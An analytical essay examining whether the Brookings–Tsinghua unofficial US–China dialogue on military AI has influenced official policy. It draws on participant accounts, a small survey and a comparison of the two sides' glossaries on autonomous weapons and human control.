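# Have Track II US–China AI Dialogues Had Real Effect? The Case of Brookings and Tsinghua

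## What the dialogue is and what is disputed

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened a group of American and Chinese experts to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in war and national security. The group has met two or three times in most years. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026. No participant speaks for a government. Diplomats call such talks Track II, while official talks between governments are Track I. Several participants suggest that their work has influenced official policy, most visibly a statement on nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Skeptics, some of them in government, doubt that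 people who hold no office can affect policy.

### Why governments put up with unofficial talks

The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in the early 1980s for a practice that had long existed under other names, as Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa recounts in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). Definitions vary. The widest covers any contact outside official channels, including business dealings and citizen exchanges. Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, found that too broad and limited the term to unofficial policy dialogue that tries to solve problems, among people who have some access to official policymakers. Because Kaye's definition requires this access, a purely academic conference would not count as Track II.

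Kaye also distinguishes "hard" from "soft" Track II. In hard Track II, participants help governments reach an agreement, as Israelis and Palestinians did at Oslo in the early 1990s. In soft Track II, they exchange views and information so that each side understands the other's positions better. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is soft, because its members compare ideas and do not draft treaties.

Foreign ministries have reasons to dislike Track II dialogues. In the foreword to Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz recalls worrying as US Secretary of State that private initiatives would confuse other countries about the US position. More than once, he had the State Department tell a foreign government that Washington was not involved in one of these initiatives.

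Governments tolerate unofficial talks mostly because they can deny them, as R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference. He said that experts explore where policies might overlap, and the governments can take up the results or walk away. Jones gives the British example of John Major, who told the House of Commons that it "would turn my stomach" to talk to the Provisional IRA when his government had already opened secret discussions through intermediaries. Unofficial contacts had by then been going on since the 1970s.

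Edelman's other reason, more mundane but perhaps as important, is that outsiders have time to spend a hundred hours on one dialogue and write fifty-page studies of every question, while serving officials do not. Neither reason depends on trust between the two governments, which Edelman says is absent. In his account, the dialogue has lasted because both governments have an interest in avoiding an unintended war.

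### How the dialogue began

At a webinar in January 2025, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described how the dialogue began (Brookings, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025, automated transcript). In July 2019, CISS held a special session on AI and its governance at the World Peace Forum, a security conference hosted by Tsinghua. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could start a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed in Beijing on 23 October, according to CISS (2021).

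Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, recalls that the thinking behind it dates to around 2018. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had alarmed people about how fast AI was improving. People in both capitals were talking about an arms race, but the two sides communicated very little about it. Meserole and colleagues feared that each side would misread the other's preparations and respond with its own. They also thought it better to start with two countries than with the whole world because, in Meserole's reading, the rules on nuclear nonproliferation took shape between two powers first and reached other countries later.

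Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl acknowledge in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue. Minderoo is the Australian foundation of Andrew Forrest, who opened the 2025 webinar and traced the idea to an earlier conversation he had with "a very senior leader". Forrest campaigns for a principle of no harm to civilians in war, so one of the funders has a cause to advance. Jones regards funding as a persistent problem for Track II, and thinks a convener stays credible only by refusing conditions and being open about who pays. Brookings names its funders, and Kahl restated its independence when introducing Forrest.

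The first chairs were John Allen, a retired general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a retired diplomat who had been China's vice minister of foreign affairs. According to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Fu had also chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later took over the American delegation. Hass directs the China center at Brookings and has also served in government. Edelman says Hass in effect ran Xi Jinping's last state visit to the United States. Edelman, also a former official, worked for years in a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. Meserole ran the Brookings initiative on AI and now heads the Frontier Model Forum.

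The project lead on the Chinese side for several years was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The team list in CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) includes two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law and several professors. The list's last line mentions a few important members "who prefer not to be identified".

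Organizers choose such people on purpose. Jones explains that officials are wary of ideas from outside the bureaucracy, and that a retired senior official can get an idea a hearing where a professor might not. Practitioners call the resulting tradeoff the Autonomy Dilemma. Well-connected participants can report results to people in government but tend to think like their former colleagues there, while independent participants think more freely but lack those contacts.

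### What happens in a round

The first three rounds lasted a day each, but later ones grew. CISS (2024) reported that more than 30 people met for two days at the tenth round, in Bali, where they compared 23 AI terms, heard about AI companies in both countries, discussed the official US–China talks on AI and worked through a simulated crisis. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic gave talks there, as did Chinese scholars.

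Fu and Allen (2020) disclose in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that both teams had agreed to keep their discussions and findings confidential until then. The original agenda they describe was almost entirely about weapons: whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled systems, how to maintain human oversight and keep force proportionate, what data militaries may use to train such systems, and what part the two countries should play in making international norms. Meserole thinks the privacy took pressure off the participants, as did dinners and side conversations, which gave them relationships to draw on when the pandemic moved the meetings online.

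Each side also circulated memos before the early rounds. Meserole found most useful the ones that described how AI systems can fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand how unpredictably these systems can fail, they will expect China to skip safeguards and field its weapons early, and will feel pressure to cut the same corners. Chinese planners who believe this about the Americans will feel the same pressure. A memo showing that the other side knows the dangers removes that reason to rush, at least for those who read it.

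The dialogue also used scenarios and war games, many of them designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. She began with simple hypotheticals meant to move participants beyond their prepared positions. These covered the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI-enabled disinformation, and the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons. When the teams could meet in person, she moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same side. She made sure the scenarios did not reveal which country had caused the accident, so that players could discuss how to keep an error from becoming a war without having to defend their own country. The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from the differences between them, since each side tended to propose the dangers that worried it most.

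According to CISS's notices, the fifth round discussed five imagined cases of escalation, and the eighth used scenarios whose subjects included drone swarms, natural disasters and large language models (CISS 2023). These exercises can teach the players a good deal, but they are poor evidence of how either military would behave. Schneider told the webinar that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military.

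| Round | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich |
| 3 | 31 October 2020 | online |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | online |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | online |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | online |
| 7 | between April 2022 and September 2023 | – |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice |
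| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich |

Over these years the focus shifted from military AI to broader AI risks. The sixth round was still about lethal autonomous weapons and the testing of military systems (CISS, 2022). In Venice, the teams discussed disinformation and catastrophic risks from advanced AI (CISS, 2024). The twelfth round produced definitions of nine terms for AI risks, which CISS published as *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). At the thirteenth round, in Dubai, the teams worked on sorting AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's notice of the round (2025). For the fourteenth round, CISS (2026) put "loss of control", meaning AI systems escaping human direction, at the top of the agenda, followed closely by misuse by non-state actors.

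### The objection and the two replies

Hass says he has heard skepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. The usual complaint is that such talks lack government buy-in, so nothing follows from them. Buy-in can mean that a government permits a dialogue, listens to its results or acts on them, and a government may well do the first without ever doing the last. In response, participants point to the glossaries of AI terms that the teams have published since August 2024 and to the Lima statement of 16 November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl told the webinar that the teams had found agreement on this principle in their own discussions and were proud to see the presidents endorse it. Forrest went further and credited the published glossary with the progress. It is uncertain whether any official uses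 the glossaries and whether the dialogue had anything to do with the Lima statement.

### What would count as transfer

The participants are claiming what scholars call "transfer", the passage of an idea from unofficial talks into official policy, whether or not a negotiation is under way. Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020), in *Transfer 2.0*, use the term more narrowly for transfer from Track II workshops to Track I negotiations. Jones notes that people can move across as well as ideas, as when someone from an unofficial dialogue later joins official talks. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, mention two more modest routes, official observers at the meetings and summary reports to government departments.

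Kaye's later RAND study, *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), divides the process into three stages, which need not come in order. In socialization, a small circle of influential people begins to think differently. In filtering, their ideas reach a wider public through the press, parliaments and civic groups. In the third stage, the ideas change policy. Kaye found plenty of socialization in the Middle East and South Asia but only a little policy change. For example, India and Pakistan now notify each other of ballistic missile tests, a measure first discussed in Track II meetings.

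Other researchers have found transfer just as uncommon. In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Çuhadar (2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and found one case of success in shaping an outcome. In that case, the participants had a working strategy for passing on their results, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. A dialogue can therefore do good work and still have no effect, for reasons that lie wholly with the governments.

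To credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with an effect on policy, three things should hold:

1. There is a documentary trace: a text, a borrowed phrase, a briefing or a person that links the official act to the dialogue.
2. The order of events is right, with the idea present in the dialogue before officials adopted it.
3. No rival explanation does better. Officials may have reached the idea on their own, or taken it from allies or from some other group of experts.

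The third test is the hardest, partly because the participants include former officials, who bring official thinking with them. Their connections make it easier for ideas to reach the government, but also make it harder to prove that an idea came from the dialogue. If a phrase appears first in a Track II paper and later in a presidential statement, the government may have taken it from the experts, or both may have taken it from the same ministry years earlier.

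Jones's account of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal shows that careful claims about the effect of unofficial talks have to be modest. Some of the deal's negotiators had earlier taken part in unofficial talks on the same issue, which is good evidence of a connection. Jones still thinks the talks probably did not cause the deal, and credits them only with making the officials familiar with one another's concerns.

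Because Track II talks are deniable, a government that took an idea from them has little reason to admit it, so official silence is only weak evidence that the dialogue had no effect. Deniability also leaves the participants as the main witnesses, as is common in this field. De Vries and Maoz (2013), in *Tracking for peace*, observed that researchers had rarely examined the effectiveness of Track II, and their own study drew on the experiences of Israeli participants.

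Nearly everything publicly known about the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings comes from participants and the institutions that host or fund them. These sources have reason to think well of the work, and participants can misremember. Meserole recalled that a few years passed before the teams published anything, but Fu and Allen's essays appeared in December 2020, fourteen months after the first round. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept to two rounds a year even when relations were at their lowest, but between April 2022 and September 2023 they held one round where that schedule would have produced two. These errors are minor, and anyone can check dates against public notices. A claim to have influenced two presidents is harder to check and needs evidence beyond the accounts of those who make it.

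## Links to the two governments: testimony, official conduct and a survey

The skeptics' best evidence concerns the Chinese military. Gregory Allen (not the John Allen who first led the American team) was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, he disclosed in 2022 that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI, and that the PLA had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. The US government had never publicly acknowledged this.

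Gregory Allen thinks that talking to other Chinese officials does not get around the refusals. The PLA is part of the Communist Party and the foreign ministry is part of the government, so Chinese diplomats have trouble speaking authoritatively for the military, even though Xi Jinping heads both. He also doubts that Beijing has much reason to go further, since it already wins approval abroad by calling for dialogue, without any of the drawbacks of holding one.

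He writes about official talks between the two militaries and does not mention the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. But he contrasts the PLA's refusals with public Chinese appeals, including those of Fu Ying, who led the Chinese team in the dialogue. A skeptic could therefore go further than he does and say that the dialogue helped Beijing look willing to talk while the people who control the weapons stayed away.

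Reuters asked the State Department about unofficial nuclear talks held in Shanghai in March 2024. According to Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a spokesperson called Track II "beneficial" but said it does not replace formal negotiations, which need people who can speak authoritatively on matters that Chinese officials often compartmentalize. A retired PLA officer may not know what serving officers are planning.

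In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues that the Americans who attend Track II meetings on AI and the people who brief congressional committees work in largely separate professional circles. Private foundations concerned with AI safety pay for the dialogues, while government contracts and donors close to the defense industry fund the security think tanks that dominate AI policy in Washington. Li also finds no mechanism for passing the dialogue's definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government.

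The combined objection is that Americans with little influence on Congress are meeting Chinese experts who cannot speak for the PLA, and that nothing they agree on is binding.

Few named critics have argued against Track II itself. Hass does not identify the skeptics he has heard, and Li wants more unofficial cooperation. William Alberque of the Stimson Center told Reuters that the Shanghai talks were useful, but advised talking to China about nuclear arms "with absolutely no expectations". The bluntest criticism comes from a participant, Jiang (2026), who writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that participants in unofficial US–China talks had warned of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but that their points "were not reflected" in policy. Jiang was referring to work that Carnegie and a Shanghai institute published in 2021,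 but was also part of the CISS delegation that met the Brookings team in Geneva in June 2026. CISS has raised the same doubt in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), a podcast hosted by Xiao Qian, which includes a segment called "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?"

### Permission

The three kinds of buy-in (permission, attention and commitment) need separate evidence.

Taking part in the dialogue implies more official approval in China than in the United States. Americans can meet Chinese scholars without asking anyone, and private foundations pay for this dialogue, so its survival under both Trump and Biden is weak evidence of what US officials think of it. But Zhu Qichao, who works at a PLA university, could hardly have taken part for several years against the PLA's wishes. The PLA apparently let at least one of its academics talk to former American officials about a subject it would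 not discuss with the Pentagon. The known facts fit both the defenders' view that this is exactly what Track II is for and a skeptic's view that the PLA had found an easy way to hear American views without conceding anything.

China's civilian officials have actively supported the talks. CISS (2026) reports that during the June visit to Geneva, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, briefed the delegation on Chinese positions and encouraged scholars to keep taking part in policy dialogues abroad. At a UN consultation the same week, Xiao Qian drew on official documents to present China's understanding of key terms in military AI. So the Chinese participants know their government's views well and can pass them on accurately. It is harder to tell whether anything they hear in the talks reaches their government.

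Beijing also let the dialogue go on when it was closing official channels. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States, but the dialogue continued at a slower pace.

### Attention

When Hass put the skeptics' doubts to Edelman in July 2026, Edelman defended the dialogue modestly, without claiming that it has special influence. He cited the deniability and spare time that outsiders enjoy, and told Brookings that an unofficial dialogue can never claim more access than an official one but may contribute better ideas than officials would otherwise have. This defense does not depend on either government committing to anything, only on officials hearing the ideas.

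The most direct evidence that officials heard about this dialogue comes from Xiao and Zhu, who say that both institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Xiao helped run the project, and Xiao and Zhu do not name the departments or say whether anyone replied. No official on either side has publicly confirmed reading the reports.

More detail is available about a different dialogue, which met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews conducted before the meeting with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Joint AI Center, and with a former senior US official who did not want to be named. The American team had already discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and expected to go over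 the results with them afterwards. The unnamed official said that former officials can also see their old colleagues informally and "debrief over a beer", and that they hope the Chinese do the same.

DefenseScoop does not say who organized the meeting, but it was almost certainly not Brookings and Tsinghua, whose rounds that year took place in Munich, Bali and Venice. The Americans who went to Thailand wanted to finish a set of standards for testing military AI. Seven months later, CNAS, a Washington think tank where Shanahan is an adjunct fellow, announced a white paper on that subject in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The white paper came out of nearly two years of talks among American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. An organization called INHR published the full text, so it was probably involved in the Thailand meeting. CNAS (2024)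 also republished part of the interview.

The Thailand interviews are therefore not direct evidence about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but they do show that Track II participants can get a hearing at the Pentagon, at least when they bring something concrete. In one of that group's exercises, an algorithm error caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The players realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could prove how carefully it had tested the system. The Americans used the exercise to persuade the Chinese to go beyond general principles, and the group began drafting rules for testing and for investigating accidents. The Pentagon's test offices could use such rules even if China never adopted them.

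The unnamed official assumed that someone at each meeting was collecting information for the Chinese government, and did not mind, because an intelligence report would get the American message to Beijing faster. An anonymous participant, possibly the same person, said that without Track II, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023, because officials first had to grow comfortable with such a complicated subject. That is plausible, but the governments had other reasons to take up AI. Both had just signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain.

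American officials sometimes ask for this help. The Wire China (2024) reports that Pentagon and White House officials asked half a dozen retired senior US officers to sound out Chinese intentions when they met their Chinese counterparts in Beijing a week before that summit.

Kahl, Hass and Edelman have similar backgrounds, so Li's picture of two separate worlds fits the senior members of the Brookings team poorly, at least in their ties to the executive branch. Li gives no figures on who testifies or who briefs whom. Contacts in the executive branch also lose value when the government changes, and Kahl's former colleagues in the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

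Even under Biden, officials may have paid little attention to the dialogue. According to Hass, the two governments came to their only AI talks of that period, in May 2024, with different expectations about the agenda. By then, the dialogue's participants had spent more than four years finding out what each side wanted to discuss. Officials who had absorbed their reports should have been better prepared.

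### Commitment

On military AI, the skeptics' case rests mostly on the conduct of both governments. The Lima statement is the only official act that participants in the dialogue present as endorsing something they had agreed. Otherwise, the PLA's position seems to have changed little since Gregory Allen wrote. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that the two defense ministers did not discuss military AI when they met in Singapore in mid-2024. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* still listed an official dialogue on military AI as something the United States could start.

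American reluctance is also a factor. Both governments declined to join the closing declaration at an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation, the arrangement Gregory Allen had warned about. However, Schneider told the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI and that the American team was still waiting for the Chinese side to do the same.

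An older series of meetings drew official participation but did not secure a commitment from Beijing to hold official talks. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) reviews 22 unofficial meetings on nuclear policy that Americans and Chinese held in Beijing and Hawaii between 2004 and 2019. Diplomats call this format Track 1.5 because serving officials attend in a private capacity. A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on the series. The PLA's nuclear missile force joined in 2009, first sending observers and later speakers. Few Track II organizers can hope for such an audience. Yet the Pentagon stopped funding the meetings in 2019 because Chinese participation had declined and Beijing still would not agree to an official nuclear dialogue. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who also advises CISS, nevertheless judges the meetings a success because they deepened understanding on both sides.

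Xiao Qian applied a similar standard to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue at the 2025 webinar. Xiao said the teams had met their original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". New sanctions made each meeting harder. Xiao argued for carrying on because scholars should prepare the ground while governments are not ready to discuss the subject directly. Xiao and Zhu had written in 2024 that official talks on military AI were unlikely in the near term, so the organizers never promised quick results. This defense is reasonable but almost impossible to refute, because the experts can say they are still preparing however long the governments do nothing.

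After the talks of May 2024, the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years, a gap that *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held five rounds in that time. Official talks resumed in September 2026 within the two countries' trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry, a civilian body separate from the PLA, announced them, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

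Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings center that Hass directs, explained a few weeks later why official talks matter even when they achieve little at first. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he stressed "buy-in from Beijing" and a "green light from the top in China". His remark was about the official dialogue and was not a criticism of Track II, but it is close to the skeptics' point. If Chinese institutions wait for a signal from the leadership before they engage, experts cannot give it, however good their ideas are.

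Official commitment also has limits. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on a phone line the two militaries had set up for crises, but the PLA did not connect the call.

### A survey of former officials and Track II participants

Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the AI governance research center GovAI, recounts the balloon episode in a September 2026 ChinaTalk article. The article also contains a small survey, the only attempt so far to compare the outlook of people who have negotiated with China with that of people who attend unofficial AI talks. The respondents were seven former US officials with experience of official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden and six people from Track II or AI safety work. They gave each of 12 possible topics for official US–China talks on AI safety two scores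 from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress on it, and one for its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials put only two topics above 50% on feasibility: nuclear risk, on which there was already an agreement, and the use of new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. The topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

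With so few respondents, the individual rankings deserve little weight. If one of the seven former officials had answered 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points on a five-point scale, enough to move a borderline topic above the 50% line. The pattern across the 12 topics is also less solid than it looks, because the same few people rated all of them, so one optimistic or pessimistic respondent shifts every score.

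Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts, and the Track II group through contacts and referrals. Nobody from the Chinese government took part. One diplomat's contacts may share a view of China that other former officials would dispute. People who think talks are hopeless seldom volunteer for Track II, so its participants were probably optimistic about talks before their first meeting. The former officials have watched negotiations fail, which may have made them better judges of talks or just wearier of them.

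The former officials expected little from government talks on most of the topics, even though the list leaned toward subjects on which American and Chinese documents agree. Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), for which Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues searched 44 policy and company documents from the two countries for common ground. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.

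The survey had no question about whether Track II works, but its results weakly suggest that the former officials see the governments themselves as the obstacle, since they rated the topics as worth discussing but doubted that official talks would get anywhere. Better ideas, which Edelman hopes to supply, would not remove that obstacle. Kimmel does not conclude that unofficial talks are useless, and urges both governments to move closer to "the margins of the Track II AI dialogues". This advice implies that officials were still keeping their distance from the dialogues in September 2026.

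## The glossaries and joint papers: what the published texts show

Officials who stay away from the meetings can still read what the participants publish. The best known publications are the glossaries of AI terms. Kahl told the Brookings webinar that the participants noticed early that they had no shared definitions, which made it hard to understand each other's views precisely. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology working group in September 2023, said that everyone agreed on managing the risks of AI, but some of the risks people raised were old cybersecurity worries that AI had made worse, and the experts first had to work out which ones were new.

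On the page that carries the American list, Brookings (2024) describes two "parallel glossaries", one by American experts and one by Chinese experts, which readers can compare. The Americans borrowed from government publications where they could, but state that their definitions are "in no case" official and that official policy will supersede them. People often take the two glossaries for a single agreed list. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily report on the webinar, wrote of a "shared glossary" that gave experts a common framework, and Forrest called it a "common glossary".

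The Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 entries. Its sources include the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, national technical standards and a paper on autonomous weapons that China submitted to UN talks in 2022. Two of the working group's 14 members, Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, work at a PLA university.

The teams began with six terms at the ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024. Three were kinds of system (weapons, unmanned and autonomous weapons systems), and the others were lethality, human-machine interaction, and the pair "autonomy and automation". Hass and Kahl wrote for Brookings that the teams compared definitions their governments' agencies had published and did not try to agree on shared ones. Brookings put the first American list online on 30 August 2024. According to CISS, the two sides proposed 20 terms for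 AI risks at the twelfth round, in February 2025, and each defined nine of them. Brookings added its nine on 15 March 2025 and one more, apparently "dual-use technology", on 20 January 2026.

Some of the later American definitions are unusual. For example, the American experts call an event an existential risk if it would permanently harm at least a fifth of humanity, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Many researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover.

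### A drone that picks its own targets

Differences between definitions matter most when governments make promises. For example, a drone might search an area, choose targets and attack them without human approval, while an operator watches and can call it back.

The American experts use the Pentagon's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The drone is therefore an autonomous weapon even though its operator can recall it.

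The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons contains no comparable definition. It repeats the Chinese government's 2022 proposal to divide these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
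- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns and expands its functions in ways that humans did not predict.

The operator can recall the drone, so it lacks at least one of these features and does not count as unacceptable. It could even count as acceptable if it stays under human control, allows human intervention at any time and complies with the laws of war.

| A weapon that picks its own targets and … | Autonomous under the US definition? | "Unacceptable" in the Chinese glossary? | "Acceptable" in the Chinese glossary? |
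|---|---|---|---|
| can be recalled by a human | yes | no | possibly |
| cannot be recalled, but attacks only military targets | yes | no | no |
| has all five features | yes | yes | no |

If the two presidents promised not to use autonomous weapons, both countries would have to give up the drone under the American definition, but Chinese officials could keep it if they understood the promise to cover only unacceptable weapons. If an American ship then met one at sea, the United States would accuse China of breaking its word, and China could deny it in good faith. China would also have given up very little, since few commanders would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that they cannot stop.

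The United States would be unlikely to make such a promise under its own definition. Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to review some of them before development and fielding, as Qi Haotian of Peking University notes in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. The Chinese categories have a different problem. A weapon that nobody can recall but that attacks only military targets (the middle row of the table) fits neither category, so it is unclear whether China would want to prohibit it.

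### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and scholars often say that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". The American experts took their definition of the term from a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, must also make effective control possible.

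The Chinese experts say the phrase is "not an official military term" and comes from scholars' papers. They understand it to mean that a human must confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

The drone fails the Chinese test because nobody approves each strike. It might pass the American test if the operator who launched it knew enough about the likely targets and the surroundings. So the Chinese experts are stricter about human control, although their government's category of unacceptable weapons is much narrower than the American definition of autonomous weapons. Their glossary also seems inconsistent, since the same drone could be an acceptable weapon "under human control" and yet not be under meaningful human control. This is probably because the weapon categories come from the government, while the scholars wrote the account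 of meaningful human control. In a negotiation, Chinese officials would presumably rely on the government's text.

Each definition covers something the other leaves out. Jeong and Yeo's October 2025 article, *Preventing Blind Trust*, cites reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target generated by an AI system called Lavender. A human did confirm those targets, as the Chinese entry requires. The American entry would also require asking whether the operator had enough information after 20 seconds to judge that the strike was lawful.

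Jeong and Yeo also write that meaningful human control is "notably absent" from the terminology of the American side. This is wrong about the glossary. The American list has an entry for it among the original military terms, as the Chinese list does, not among the ten later additions. The claim is more defensible if it refers to US government policy, which uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Either way, a joint promise of meaningful human control would depend on a phrase that neither military uses as an official term.

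### What the comparison is good for

The working group wanted to learn why the two sides define terms differently, and Dong Ting thinks that critics who look for agreement miss this purpose. Dong attributes the different definitions to technological traditions, security cultures and perceptions of risk. Work on terminology could also continue when US–China talks on substantive issues had become difficult.

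Some entries support Dong's view. The American experts define a "decision point" as a moment and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts found no exact equivalent and instead defined decision-making as a process in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and decides. A rule requiring a human "at every decision point" would therefore be hard to translate into Chinese military practice. The Chinese experts also describe "target confirmation" as something the AI system does. An American who heard in a crisis that a target had been confirmed might wrongly assume that a person had checked it.

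Negotiators who know about these differences can avoid the disputed terms and describe the conduct they want. They could promise, for instance, that a human will always be able to call off a weapon that picks its own targets. This seems to be the best argument for the glossaries, and it holds even if the two sides don't agree on a single definition.

The glossaries have gaps, however. The American one still has no entry for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, although participants at the webinar discussed why the Chinese team was more doubtful about it. Dong gave a philosophical reason, that Chinese thought treats intelligence as an endless accumulation of experience, and a commercial one, that Chinese start-ups have to make money sooner. Schneider replied that the important question is when leaders come to believe they have AGI and start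 delegating strategic decisions to it.

Xiao Qian hopes for a joint glossary eventually. As a precedent, Xiao cited the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, known as the P5) published in 2022, after what Xiao said were ten years of difficult discussions. The first edition took only about four years. According to the foreword of the P5's *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), the five governments set up a working group in 2011 and published that edition in 2015, with China coordinating. They decided to start a second phase in January 2019, and China submitted the resulting edition to the treaty's review conference on behalf of all five, in a working paper of the P5 (2021).

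The precedent shows that China and the United States can agree on definitions in a sensitive field within about four years, although in that case governments did the work. A P5 statement in a collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) refers to "an agreed glossary", but the Brookings and Tsinghua lists are not an agreed glossary.

An earlier glossary project is closer to what the dialogue is trying to do. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that a committee of American and Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms and that this work "led to" the P5 glossary of 2015. If so, American and Chinese experts have already started a glossary that their governments took over. But the Academies are describing their own project, so their claim needs the same caution as those of the dialogue's participants.

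Jeong and Yeo's other criticism, that the two sides have not finalized an agreed glossary, is correct. A promise that each side reads differently may be worse than none, because each government will expect things the other never meant to promise.

### The delegations' papers on military AI

Members of both teams have also written about what their governments should do. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson offers a model of how AI could cause a military crisis, and Kahl, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of CISS respond. CISS posted Xiao's response (2025) on 18 November 2025, two days after the thirteenth round ended.

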